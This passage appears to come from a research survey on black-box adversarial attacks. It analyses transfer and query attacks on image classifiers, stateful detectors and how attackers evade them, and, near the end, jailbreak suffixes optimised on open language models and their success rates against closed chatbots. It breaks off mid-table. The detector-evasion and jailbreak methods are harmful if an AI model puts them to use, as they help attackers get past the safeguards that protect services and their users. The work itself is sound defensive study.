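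This improvement makes the classifier less accurate for honest users. The new training adds 68 wrong labels per thousand ordinary pictures, whereas the detector wrongly flags about one legitimate query in a thousand. The ImageNet results of Tramèr and colleagues show that the loss of accuracy can be much smaller, so its size depends on the model and the details of training.

The test also favored the defense, because the attacker's surrogate came from the same family as the networks used in training, and one of the two attack methods had generated the training inputs. Testing against a single held-out surrogate cannot establish how well the model would perform against a very different network or a stronger attack method.

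### Blacklight and the decision to reject queries

In *Blacklight* (2022), Li, Shan and colleagues objected that canceling accounts does little against an attacker who can open more. In one example, Chen's detector stopped 6 of an attacker's 328 queries, and the answers to the other 322 were enough to finish the attack. Their system, Blacklight, compares queries across all accounts and rejects each suspicious query without banning anyone. This also makes a false alarm less serious, because an honest customer loses one answer rather than the account.

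Sharing a history across accounts requires a fast way to search it. With a million stored pictures, Chen's detector took 12 seconds per query. Blacklight first adds a secret random pattern to its copy of the picture and rounds the pixel values. It then slides a window of 20 values along the picture, one position at a time, which gives 3,053 overlapping stretches for a CIFAR-10 picture. A one-way hash function converts each stretch into a number that is practically impossible to trace back. Blacklight keeps 50 of these numbers, chosen by their numerical order, as the picture's fingerprint and flags a new query if more than 25 of them match those of any stored picture. Looking up matching numbers is much faster than measuring the distance to every stored picture, and the whole check took 4 to 8 milliseconds.

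Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight query attacks on four image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It detected every attack, usually within two to eight queries, although detecting the slower boundary attack took up to 42 on average. When Blacklight rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. A version for text also detected all runs of three attacks on a film review classifier, typically at the second query.

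They left surrogate attacks to other defenses, arguing that these attacks are much less successful when they are targeted or the model is large, and that ensemble adversarial training and related methods already address them. They described a surrogate attack as beginning with queries to the target to collect training data, which leaves out an attacker who downloads a surrogate and sends the target nothing until the input is ready. The claim about targeted attacks is also weaker for small images such as those in CIFAR-10, where most of Suya and colleagues' targeted inputs transferred.

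Li, Shan and colleagues ran one test of a combined defense. They trained an ensemble of three networks on adversarial inputs, placed Blacklight in front of it, and attacked it with a surrogate method published in 2017. The attack never succeeded. They don't report how often the same attack succeeds against a normally trained model, so its failure could reflect a strong defense or a weak attack.

### Detectors that examine longer sequences

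Later researchers tried to make detectors harder to evade and less likely to flag honest customers who submit similar pictures. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that detects attacks from groups of related queries. The system links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are close enough. Attack queries form large clusters because each is derived from earlier ones, while most honest queries remain unconnected. The system adds up the similarity scores in each cluster and passes statistical outliers to a neural network that examines the cluster's shape.

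This method needs more than a single close match, because its neural network examines only clusters of more than 15 queries. It took about 20 queries on average to detect an attack, while Blacklight took about five in the same experiments. However, it produced far fewer false positives, flagging 0.23 percent of frames from a collection of face videos, compared with 31.68 percent for Blacklight. Li, Shan and colleagues had reported 1.74 percent for Blacklight on frames from the same collection. The difference may come from how the two groups selected the frames, and it shows how much a false positive rate can depend on the test traffic.

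Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can build adversarial inputs only by querying the target and can use no other information, which rules out transfer attacks. Even under this assumption, needing few queries helped the attacker. The two attacks with the highest success rates against their system, 18 and 20 percent on CIFAR-10, needed fewer than ten queries on some pictures.

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compare the changes between queries instead of the queries themselves. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are successive queries, their detector calculates the cosine similarity between x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂. Geometry explains why this reveals an attack. Suppose the attacker adds a faint random pattern u to a picture, then subtracts it, and then adds a new pattern v. The first change is −2u and the second is u + v. Random patterns in thousands of dimensions have nearly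 equal lengths and are almost at right angles, so the similarity comes out close to

$$\frac{-2u\cdot(u+v)}{\lVert 2u\rVert\,\lVert u+v\rVert}\approx-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx-0.707$$

Park and colleagues observed a strong peak at that value for the gradient-estimating attack, while honest users' pictures produced widely spread values. Their detector collects the latest 256 values in a histogram, which a small neural network classifies as an attack or not. It detected at least 99.4 percent of the sampled attack sequences across six query attacks and two image collections. It still flagged 18 percent of closely similar film frames, compared with 25 percent for Blacklight.

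The detector needs three queries to compute a single value and 258 to fill a histogram, so it has no data when an attacker submits one finished input. The main experiments cover only query attacks, and Park and colleagues do not pair the detector with a defense against transfer attacks.

Attackers who adapt their queries to a defense have also weakened several of these detectors. A 2026 re-evaluation of stateful defenses examined systems with claimed robustness of 100 percent against query attacks. It too assumed that such defenses are not meant to counter zero-query attacks. It found that randomly cropping and resizing inputs made query attacks less successful. Cropping also affects the first submission, so it might lower the transfer rate, but the reported improvement is for query attacks.

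| Defense | What it compares | Queries before detection | Treatment of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A query and its 50 nearest neighbors in one account | At least 51 | Tested with ensemble adversarial training and one held-out surrogate |
| Blacklight | Fingerprints across all accounts | Usually 2–8 | One surrogate attack tested against a combined defense |
| Query provenance analysis | Clusters of linked queries | About 20 on average | Excluded by assumption |
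| Query update analysis | The latest 256 similarities between changes | 258 for a full histogram | Absent from the main experiments |

The two newer detectors need longer sequences of queries than Blacklight does to flag an attack. This can help them recognize attacks that avoid close matches, but it also makes it easier for attacks that need only a few queries to go undetected.

### Is transfer already a solved problem?

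These papers leave transfer attacks to other defenses, which makes sense if one of those defenses reliably stops them. The best recent evidence that one does is *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), which tested 13 transfer and query attacks against strong ImageNet defenses. One of the strongest transfer attacks succeeded 87.39 percent of the time against a standard model and 2.17 percent against a model with adversarial training from 2020. *RobustBlack* concludes that simple adversarial training is enough to stop most of the attacks it tested. Models that resisted attackers with full access to their weights also tended to resist attackers without it.

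Attackers can download robust models too, and in the same experiments, using them as surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points across attacks and targets. The success rate of one attack, which combines several surrogates with feedback from the target, rose from 1.26 to 12.55 percent against the most robust models. A stateful defense might interrupt that attack because it uses queries, but the average increase suggests that surrogate choice matters for transfer in general. Djilani and colleagues checked the 20 leading defenses on a public ranking and found that none of their designers had examined whether publishing the model would help attackers.

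The size of the alteration also matters. Djilani and colleagues allowed each color value to change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, while Chen and colleagues allowed the equivalent of almost 13 in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger transferred alterations defeated a model trained on small ones. A rate of 2.17 percent at the smaller limit is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate at the larger one.

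The theory behind ensemble adversarial training does not promise general protection either. The guarantee of Tramèr and colleagues covers a future transfer attack only if that attack is not "much stronger" on average than the attacks used in training. In the 2017 contest between attackers and defenders, the winning defense classified 95.3 percent of adversarial pictures correctly on average but only 11.8 percent under the attack that hurt it most. The defense with the best worst-case result, which added random changes to a model trained with the ensemble method, classified at least 53.6 percent correctly under every attack. Some of those attacks used the published weights of the underlying model, so the figures include more than pure transfer. Still, an operator facing attackers who can choose their method should care more about the worst result than the average.

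The training that Chen and colleagues used against transfer attacks also helped against query attacks. When they combined it with their query detector, the success rate of the best gradient-estimating attack fell from 76 to 17 percent, though the boundary attack still succeeded 95 percent of the time, with 391 detections. The detector did not lower the transfer rate τ, so the combined system's robustness is at most 1 − τ. The evidence suggests that transfer is manageable for image classifiers when the alterations are small and the operator accepts some loss of accuracy. Calling it solved would require similar results against stronger surrogates and larger alterations. PubDef, a later defense that trains a model against attacks from public surrogates, addresses part of that gap.

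### What a detection rate of 100 percent measures

In the Blacklight experiments, an attack counts as detected if the system flags at least one of its queries before the attack finishes. By that standard, a detector can detect every attack without stopping any of them. Chen's detector raised hundreds of alarms during each boundary attack, but every attack succeeded because the attacker kept opening new accounts. Li, Shan and colleagues repeated this test with eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Chen's detector flagged only about 1 to 2 percent of the queries, and the attacks succeeded as often as without it.

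The success rate after the operator responds to the alarms is more informative. With Blacklight, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. This is strong evidence that Blacklight works against attacks that normally succeed, but it means less for attacks that usually fail even without a defense. One label-only attack, for example, succeeded against undefended models 1 percent of the time on handwritten digits and 20 percent of the time on ImageNet.

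The share of queries that Blacklight flags can also depend on the version of the attack. Li, Shan and colleagues reported that it flagged 95.1 percent of the queries in a targeted boundary attack on ImageNet, while Li, Zhang and colleagues measured 3 percent for an untargeted version. Both groups reported that Blacklight prevented the attack from succeeding.

Even tests that involve surrogates need to examine first queries separately. Li, Shan and colleagues ran two hybrid attacks from transferred starting points on CIFAR-10 and reported that Blacklight detected all of them, on average at the second query. But an attack that succeeds on its first query has no second query to detect. Perhaps none of the starting inputs transferred, or the test excluded those that did. The attacker may also have submitted the original picture first, which would have given Blacklight something to match. An operator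 cannot tell from the reported detection rate which of these happened, though the implications are very different.

Chen's transfer results show that a detector can catch every query attack and still miss transfer attacks. If a thousand attackers each submit one targeted input built on the held-out surrogate, about 188 succeed against the normally trained classifier, with or without a detector. Ensemble adversarial training reduces that number to about 10. The detector becomes useful when the remaining 990 try to improve their failed inputs with queries, and a detection rate of 100 percent measures only how often it detects those attempts.

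## Experiments that combine a transferred input with a few queries

An attacker whose first submission fails will continue with queries only if success is worth the queries it takes. Starting the query attack from the failed input can reduce the number needed, because that input already fools the surrogates and so may be closer to the target's decision boundary than the original photograph is. In 2019, Suya and colleagues measured how many queries this saves.

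### Three hypotheses and one useful attack

Their attacker had several surrogates for the target's task and could see the probability the target gave to every label. They proposed three ways in which surrogates and queries might help each other:

- A failed transferred input is a better starting point for a query attack than the original picture.
- The target's answers during a query attack can retrain the surrogates, so that later inputs transfer more often.
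- The surrogates' gradients can point the query attack in useful directions.

Better starting points helped against every normally trained target. Retraining helped only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where it raised the transfer rate from about 61 percent to between 75 and 77 percent. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the rate from about 66 percent to 41 percent or less, and the attacks then needed more queries. Suya and colleagues suspect that the pictures from a query attack are too similar to be good training data. They found no support for using the surrogates' gradients, which were almost at right angles to the target's. However, they note that other researchers had used such gradients successfully in untargeted attacks.

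Their main experiments with the hybrid attack therefore use only the first idea, which is to start the query attack from the transferred input when that input fails, instead of from the original picture. The limit on the alteration is still measured from the original picture, so this starting point does not allow a larger total change.

Suya and colleagues tried this on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on 100 from ImageNet, always aiming for a label to which the target model gave a very low probability. For the queries, they used either NES, the gradient-estimating attack of Ilyas and colleagues, or AutoZOOM, which needs only about two queries per gradient estimate. The last two columns show the total number of queries, including those used in failed attacks, divided by the number of successes.

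| Dataset and query method | Transfer rate τ | Success from original | Success of hybrid | Queries per success from original | Queries per success of hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 91.3% | 98.9% | 1,610 | 282 |
| MNIST, NES | 62.8% | 77.5% | 89.2% | 3,284 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 92.9% | 98.2% | 1,203 | 276 |
| CIFAR-10, NES | 63.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 1,091 | 340 |
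| ImageNet, AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 95.4% | 98.0% | 44,354 | 30,089 |
| ImageNet, NES | 3.4% | 100% | 100% | 18,797 | 14,430 |

The paper gives a limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet picture, but it also reports an attack that always succeeded and averaged 18,797 queries, so the real limit must have been higher.

The hybrid attack saves queries through direct transfers and better starting points, and the share from each differs greatly between datasets. On CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM used about 1,117,000 queries on the thousand original pictures, and the hybrid used 271,000. The reported averages imply that AutoZOOM spent roughly 490,000 of its queries on the 636 pictures that transferred, each of which took the hybrid one query. Better starting points cut the number of queries for the other 364 from roughly 630,000 to 270,000. This split assumes that AutoZOOM's failures were all among the pictures that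 did not transfer. On ImageNet with NES, direct transfers explain only about a tenth of the saving, and better starting points explain the rest.

A direct transfer attack avoids the run of similar queries that a stateful defense detects. Using a transferred input as the starting point for a query attack only shortens that run. On ImageNet, the hybrid with NES needs 23 percent fewer queries than the ordinary attack, but it still sends 14,430 near-copies of one photograph, which are easy to detect.

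### Adversarially trained targets

Most of the advantage disappeared when the target was adversarially trained and the surrogates were not. For untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 model trained this way, the transfer rate was 10.1 percent, and the hybrid saved 3.8 percent of the queries with AutoZOOM and 0.7 percent with NES. On the corresponding MNIST model, the hybrid saved less than 1 percent with AutoZOOM and about 17 percent with NES, but both attacks failed on more than 90 percent of the images.

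Suya and colleagues then replaced the CIFAR-10 surrogates with two adversarially trained ones. The transfer rate rose to 40.7 percent, and the savings rose to 20.5 percent with AutoZOOM and 32.1 percent with NES. Their explanation is that adversarially trained models rely on the main features of a picture, while ordinary models also rely on faint, noisy ones, so an alteration that exploits the noisy features does little to a model that ignores them. The opposite mismatch also hurts the attacker. With adversarially trained surrogates, the transfer rate against the ordinary CIFAR-10 target fell from 63.6 to 18.4 percent.

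Suya and colleagues tried all 31 combinations of their five surrogates, and none worked well against both the ordinary target and the adversarially trained one. Inputs made with all five surrogates transferred to the ordinary target 63.5 percent of the time and to the adversarially trained one 9.5 percent of the time, perhaps because the optimization concentrated on the surrogates that were easiest to fool. An operator could therefore gain some protection by not disclosing how it trained a model. This protection may not last, because an attacker can submit a few inputs made with each set of surrogates and see which set's inputs transfer more often. If the inputs come from different photographs, a similarity detector will not flag them.

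### Attackers who can choose their pictures

An attacker who has a hundred pictures and needs only ten successes can abandon the difficult ones. Among the CIFAR-10 pictures that did not transfer, NES needed an average of 933 queries per picture, but only 51 for the easiest tenth. On ImageNet, the figures were about 14,800 and 1,522.

The attacker doesn't know in advance which pictures are easy, so Suya and colleagues tested two ways of guessing. Before contacting the target, they ranked the pictures by how quickly the attack fooled the surrogates. After submitting each altered picture once, they ranked the failures by how close the target's probabilities had come to the desired label. On ImageNet with AutoZOOM, this procedure took 78,844 queries to obtain ten successes from a hundred pictures. That is 72 percent fewer than the 285,855 queries needed when attacking the pictures in random order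 and finishing each before starting the next.

Part of that saving comes from submitting every picture once before querying any repeatedly. An attacker who did this without ranking the pictures would get three or four successes from the first hundred submissions and would need about 31,000 queries for each additional success, or roughly 206,000 queries in total. The ranking accounts for the remaining drop to 78,844.

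The order of the two stages matters even more when the attacker needs only one success. The procedure needed 28 queries on average, compared with about 15,000 for an attacker who takes pictures in random order and finishes each one before starting the next. The ranking had no visible effect here, because if three pictures in a hundred transfer, submitting them in random order reaches the first one after about 25 attempts. The ranking did help against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, where the attacker found ten successes among a thousand pictures after 20 submissions instead of 101.

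These early successes all come from unrelated pictures, so a similarity detector would miss them. An attacker who will accept any wrong label on any picture may not need to alter anything. Chen and colleagues point out that their CIFAR-10 classifier, which is 92 percent accurate, would misclassify about one unaltered picture in 13.

### Searching over surrogates instead of pixels

The hybrid attack of 2019 still searches among all possible alterations of a picture once the first submission has failed. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, describe a method called BASES that searches a much smaller space. The attacker builds each input on 20 surrogates at once by minimizing a weighted sum of their errors relative to the desired label:

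$$x^*(w)=\arg\min_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i\,L_i(x)$$

Lᵢ is small when surrogate i gives the label the attacker wants, and the weight wᵢ determines how much that surrogate counts. The attacker creates the first input with equal weights for all surrogates. If it fails, the attacker creates two new inputs, one with a single weight raised and the other with that same weight lowered, submits both, and keeps the version that brings the target closer to the desired label. The next round adjusts a different weight.

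The search needs few queries because the attacker has only 20 weights to adjust, while a standard ImageNet picture contains about 150,000 pixel values. The candidates are also good because each has been optimized to fool the surrogates before the attacker sends it to the target. The attacker needs the queries only to find out which surrogates most resemble the target. Cai and colleagues found that the search performed about as well as one that adjusted the weights using the target's exact gradient.

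In targeted attacks on three ImageNet classifiers, BASES succeeded on 95.9 to 99.7 percent of pictures with an average of 1.8 to 3.0 queries. The strongest earlier methods in the comparison needed 70 to 101 queries and succeeded on 85 to 95 percent. The average for BASES is low largely because the first submission, which relies on transfer alone, often succeeds. Against VGG-19, the hardest of the three targets, the first submission succeeded 54 percent of the time, and allowing up to 50 queries raised this to 96 percent.

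Cai and colleagues also ran a version of the earlier hybrid strategy. They submitted the equally weighted input to a DenseNet-121 classifier and, if it failed, continued with a strong query attack on the pixels. The first submission succeeded on 75.5 percent of pictures. The pixel attack then succeeded on 33.9 percent of the remaining pictures, using about 238 queries each, which brought the total to 83.8 percent. BASES reached 99.4 percent on the same target.

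The 75.5 percent is far higher than the 3.4 percent that Suya and colleagues had measured on another DenseNet three years earlier. Cai and colleagues used 20 surrogates instead of three, allowed each color value to change by 16 on the 0–255 scale instead of about 13, and did not always aim for the least likely label. The experiments do not show how much each difference contributed, but an operator who relied on the 2019 rate would have badly underestimated the risk.

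The average query counts also understate the work an attacker must do. Cai and colleagues report a mean of 24.5 queries for the pixel-based hybrid, which matches the other figures only if the mean leaves out pictures on which the attack failed. If the same is true of BASES, and each failure used all 50 queries, the average on VGG-19 rises from 3.0 to about 5 queries per success, which is still very low. Building one input with 20 surrogates also took about 18 seconds on the graphics card used in these experiments.

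BASES normally needs the target's probabilities, but an attacker can also prepare the whole sequence of inputs in advance by running the search against another public model. Cai and colleagues did this, then submitted the inputs one at a time to six classifiers that returned only labels. The attack succeeded almost every time on five of them. The sixth, a vision transformer with a very different design from most of the surrogates, gave the desired label for 18 percent of pictures on the first submission and for 63 percent by the end of the sequence. Trying several prepared inputs can therefore succeed much more often than trying one, even when the attacker learns from the target only whether to stop.

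In a smaller test on a commercial service, Cai and colleagues chose 100 pictures that Google Cloud Vision labeled correctly and tried to change the top label to anything else. They succeeded on 91 percent, with an average of 2.9 queries per picture, while an earlier method reportedly needed about eight in a similar experiment. Google's service returned a ranked list, usually of ten labels, drawn from a largely unknown set that includes objects, activities, places and species. Several labels can fit one picture, so a new top label isn't always wrong, and the share of harmful errors may be lower than 91 percent.

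### What a detector could notice in three queries

The 50-neighbor detector of Chen and colleagues cannot raise an alarm before an account's 51st query, and BASES stops at 50. Using the same account to attack a second picture would not help the detector much, because the queries about the first picture are not close to the new ones. Against VGG-19, the attack would therefore still succeed about 96 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for transfer alone. The newer system of Lee and colleagues needs at least 15 similar queries to recognize an attack and does so within about 20 on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, so it too would miss most BASES attacks.

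Blacklight, which looks for a single close match, could flag the second query. Li and colleagues tested it against simulated attacks that were much faster than any query attack of the time. They assumed an attacker could obtain perfect gradients from the target, so that each step of a white-box attack would take only one query. Blacklight detected every attack of one type, which took 6.3 queries on average, and 81 percent of another type, which took 3.1. They also thinned recordings of five ordinary query attacks to ten queries each. Blacklight detected between 31 and 100 percent of these, depending on the attack.

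These simulations are only a rough guide to BASES. Blacklight requires many stretches of rounded pixel values to match exactly, and inputs built with different weights may differ more than successive steps of an ordinary attack. Cai and colleagues did not test their method against a detector. If Blacklight matched and rejected the second version of every image, the attacker would have only the first submission, and success on VGG-19 would fall back to 54 percent. A 50-neighbor detector would not reduce success at all.

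### The expected cost of an attack

A short formula shows when a failed transfer is worth pursuing. Let Q be the mean number of further queries after a failed transfer, whether or not they lead to success. Every attack uses one query for the first submission, which this count includes. With probability 1 − τ the submission fails, and the attacker sends Q more on average. The expected number of queries per picture is therefore

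$$1+(1-\tau)Q$$

On CIFAR-10 with AutoZOOM, τ is 0.636 and Q is about 742, which gives 271 queries per picture. Dividing by the 98.2 percent success rate gives the 276 queries per success in the table above. Q must be measured on pictures whose transfer failed, because these are harder than average. Even when AutoZOOM started from the original pictures, it needed more than twice as many queries for the ones whose transfer failed as for the ones that transferred.

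An attacker who must succeed with one particular picture needs Q₀ queries on average without a surrogate. The hybrid attack needs fewer if 1 + (1 − τ)Q is less than Q₀. Even if the failed input gives no head start, so that Q equals Q₀, the hybrid still needs fewer queries as long as τ is greater than 1/Q₀. For an attack of 1,117 queries, a transfer rate of one in a thousand is enough to make up for the extra submission, and a better starting point saves more. A pure query attack is the better choice only when the attacker has no suitable surrogate, when the surrogate's input is a worse start than the original, or when obtaining a surrogate takes more resources than it saves.

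Training a surrogate can take many queries. The surrogate-training attack that Chen and colleagues tested used 8,192 queries for each picture, and its targeted version did not work. Hybrids need few queries because they start with surrogates that fit the target and take no queries to obtain. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) considerably weaken the requirement that the surrogate fit the target. They built inputs on one public model, CLIP, which matches pictures to written descriptions and can therefore stand in for classifiers with many different label sets. Starting existing attacks from these inputs reduced the number of queries by nearly 80 percent.

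An attacker who will accept success on any picture can either query a failed picture further or submit a new one. A new picture succeeds with probability τ, so submitting new pictures takes 1/τ queries per success. If further queries succeed on a share h of the failed pictures, each extra success takes Q/h queries. The table compares these query counts for four attacks. The last two rows assume that every failed attack used its full budget.

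| Attack | τ | Queries per success with new pictures | Queries per success with failed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM hybrid | 63.6% | 1.6 | 781 |
| ImageNet, NES hybrid | 3.4% | 29 | 14,939 |
| VGG-19, BASES | 54% | 1.9 | about 9 |
| DenseNet-121, pixel-based hybrid | 75.5% | 1.3 | about 1,200 |

In every row, trying new pictures takes fewer queries per success than continuing to work on the failures, even at a transfer rate of 3.4 percent. The result would change if the transfer rate were low and the search very efficient. For example, an attacker who needs 29 new pictures per success but only nine further queries per rescued failure would do better to keep working on the failures. Trying new pictures is also not an option for someone who needs to get one particular image past a filter.

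Detection adds a further cost. Suppose success is worth V to the attacker, each query costs c, the further queries lead to D detections on average, and each detection costs L, such as the price of a new account. Continuing after a failed transfer pays only if

$$hV > cQ + LD$$

A defense can act on several of these terms; canceling accounts, for example, raises LD. If AutoZOOM's queries on CIFAR-10 triggered an alarm every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for Chen's detector, an attack that starts from the original picture would use up about 22 accounts. The hybrid would use about 15 when the transfer fails and none when it succeeds, or about five on average, so the transferred start would cut the number of accounts used by about three quarters. This is only an illustration, because AutoZOOM needs probabilities and Chen's detector protects services that return only labels.

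Rejecting similar queries lowers h instead. If the detector blocks every useful answer, h is close to zero and further queries are pointless. The attacker then does best with pure transfer, and the defense reaches its maximum of 1 − τ. Pure transfer is also best when the query budget is too small for the search. With ten queries per picture, an attacker using AutoZOOM or NES would gain little beyond τ, while one using BASES would gain a great deal. Hybrids are most dangerous when the attacker needs a particular input to succeed, has surrogates that fit the target, and can finish before the detector has enough queries to compare.

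### Language models

Recent attacks on language models often need only a handful of queries, so starting from a transferred input saves fewer of them. *Diagnose Before You Refine*, a paper from October 2026, tests a query attack that revises a forbidden request after each failure. The attack's average success rate on five open models was 84.4 percent with a budget of ten queries and 86.8 percent with 40. With ten queries, it succeeded on 78 percent of requests to GPT-4.1-mini and 66 percent of requests to Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, two closed models. A transferred input could save at most nine of those ten queries. An attacker might still want to use one, because a single submission gives the operator no sequence of queries to examine.

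*Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) comes closer to a hybrid, because its attacks started with a prepared text and then improved it with up to 200 queries.

| Target | Success before queries | Success after queries | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 98% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 100% | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 15.2 |
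| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 40% | 79.3 |

Earlier researchers had adapted the starting texts to particular models, so the rates before querying are not pure transfer rates. They still show that a failed first attempt can be a poor predictor of the final result. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every starting text, but querying then succeeded on all requests to one model and 40 percent of requests to the other.

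The mean of 79 queries for Claude Sonnet 4 also appears to leave out failures. If the 60 percent of attacks that failed had each used all 200 queries, they alone would have raised the mean to at least 120. Including those failures at 200 queries each gives about 380 queries per success. The correction is small for the models where nearly every attack succeeded.

In most cases these counts would be too low to trigger a 50-neighbor detector, and it is unclear whether an image detector's measure of similarity would work for text queries anyway. An attacker can reword a request without changing its aim. A detector that compares wording may fail to link the versions, while one that compares topics may flag an ordinary user who rephrases a question several times. The query counts in the two papers don't show how often either error would occur. The closed models in both papers are also either small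 or, as of late 2026, superseded, so the success rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

### From laboratory counts to real services

Most of the image experiments gave the attacker favorable conditions. Suya and colleagues chose pictures that the target already classified correctly and let the attacker see every probability. A real attacker may need a query to check the original photograph's label. The surrogates also shared the target's label set and usually its training data. Xu and colleagues note that most research on transfer makes this assumption and cite a case in which unsuitable surrogates lowered success by 40 percent.

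An average also doesn't show how much the number of queries varies between pictures. On DenseNet-121, BASES needed a median of one query, but some pictures took 13. A limit just above the mean will stop only some of the long attacks. To choose a limit, an operator needs the full curve of success against queries, with failed attempts included and the first submission shown separately.

The largest unknown is how a service responds to an attack. In the Google Cloud Vision test, the attack changed the top label of 91 of 100 pictures, but the test doesn't show whether Google noticed, whether it would have acted after a thousand pictures, or how the current version would behave. The values of D and L in the cost formula depend on monitoring rules and account checks that companies rarely publish. Only the operator can find out how many of an attack's queries the service's defenses would have let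 through.

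## Tests of optimized jailbreak suffixes on closed language models

An attacker can build a universal suffix on open language models, add it to a forbidden request and submit the result once to a closed chatbot. Since 2023, researchers have measured success rates from zero to 99 percent on commercial models. Much of that range comes from differences in the target model, the kind of text and the number of attempts allowed per request.

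The tests also differ in the type of attack. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider who hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping that someone else's AI agent will read and follow them. Either attack can use a nonsensical string of word fragments and punctuation, as automatic searches often produce, or fluent prose that a person could have written. A success rate for one combination of attack and text style is weak evidence about the others.

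### What the search looks for

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Once a model has begun to comply with a request, it usually continues. Zou and colleagues relied on this tendency. For each harmful request in a training set, they wrote an opening phrase in which the model agrees to help. They then searched for a suffix that made those openings as probable as possible.

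The search is harder than it is for images because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only replace a token with a different one. The gradient is therefore a rough guide to which replacements look promising. The search tries some of them on the open model, keeps the best and repeats. To make one suffix work on many requests and many models, Zou and colleagues added up the scores for all the training requests across several open models. The attack does not use the target model until the suffix is finished.

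The suffixes carried over well to new requests when tested on the model they were built on. A suffix built on the open model Vicuna-7B drew harmful answers from it to 98 percent of 100 requests that the search had not used. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, the figure was 84 percent. These figures do not measure transfer to other models.

### The 2023 results on closed models

Zou and colleagues built two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on those models plus two from Guanaco, another open family. They joined the three suffixes into one long string, which gave them four candidates for each request. They tested the suffixes with 388 harmful requests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Google's PaLM 2. The Vicuna column below shows results for the better of the two Vicuna suffixes.

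| Target | Request alone | Vicuna suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Three suffixes joined | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |

The paper reports 46.9 percent for GPT-4 in its table but 53.6 percent in its text. Its two figures for GPT-3.5, 86.6 and 87.9 percent, differ less. Only the table breaks the results down by suffix, so it is the better basis for further calculation.

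On GPT-3.5, success rose from 47.4 percent with one ordinary suffix to 86.6 percent with any of the four. The second number is not a transfer rate, because the attacker could submit the same request up to four times. Most of the gain didn't require retries, since the joined suffix succeeded 79.6 percent of the time in a single submission. On GPT-4, the joined suffix did worse than the shorter ones. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4 more often failed to understand the long input and asked for clarification. An attacker working offline could not have known which of the two models would react this way.

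PaLM 2's answers varied from one run to the next, so Zou and colleagues checked eight answers per request and counted a success if any of them complied. This gives a higher success rate than checking a single answer would. The low rate for Claude 2 is hard to interpret because Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter had blocked some requests before they reached the model. They observed this filter only on Anthropic's chat website and not in the interface for developers, so it can explain the low rate only to the extent that the tests went through the website.

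They also tried a version of the hybrid attack in which a person did the searching. One researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of these requests then succeeded. A patient attacker could therefore achieve a success rate well above 86.6 percent on that model.

### Do different suffixes fail on the same requests?

The table makes it possible to test whether several candidates fail independently, as the simplest formula for repeated attempts assumes. For GPT-4, the three listed suffixes would then give a combined success rate of

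$$1-(1-0.345)(1-0.291)(1-0.242)\approx 0.648$$

This leaves out the weaker Vicuna suffix, whose success rate must be between zero and 34.5 percent. Including it puts the prediction between 65 and 77 percent. The same calculation gives these ranges for the other targets.

| Target | Success if failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 93–95% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 65–77% | 46.9% |
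| Claude 1 | 63–64% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 63–74% | 66.0% |

On four of the five targets, the suffixes tended to fail on the same requests. On GPT-4, the other three suffixes together succeeded on only 19 percent of the requests where the best suffix failed. If the suffixes had failed independently, that figure would have been at least 46 percent.

On Claude 2, one suffix succeeded on seven of the 388 requests and another on five, but the four suffixes succeeded on only eight different requests in total. Those two suffixes must therefore have succeeded on at least four of the same requests. If they had succeeded independently at these rates, they would have had no request in common about nine times in ten.

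Some of this overlap was unavoidable, because the joined suffix contains the other three. The requests also differed in difficulty. GPT-4 complied with 8 percent of them without any suffix, and those probably counted as successes for most of the suffixes. PaLM 2 is the exception, perhaps because drawing eight varying answers made each result partly random.

*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, November 2026) allows a second test with many more candidates. Rajput and Subramanyam trained a small generator on 1,686 suffixes that other researchers had built on three open models. The generator can produce 100 new suffixes in about 0.04 seconds. They tested its suffixes with 100 harmful requests on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which was not one of the three source models. The last column below assumes that each suffix has a 5 percent chance of success and that failures are independent.

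| Suffixes tried per request | Observed success | Success if failures were independent |
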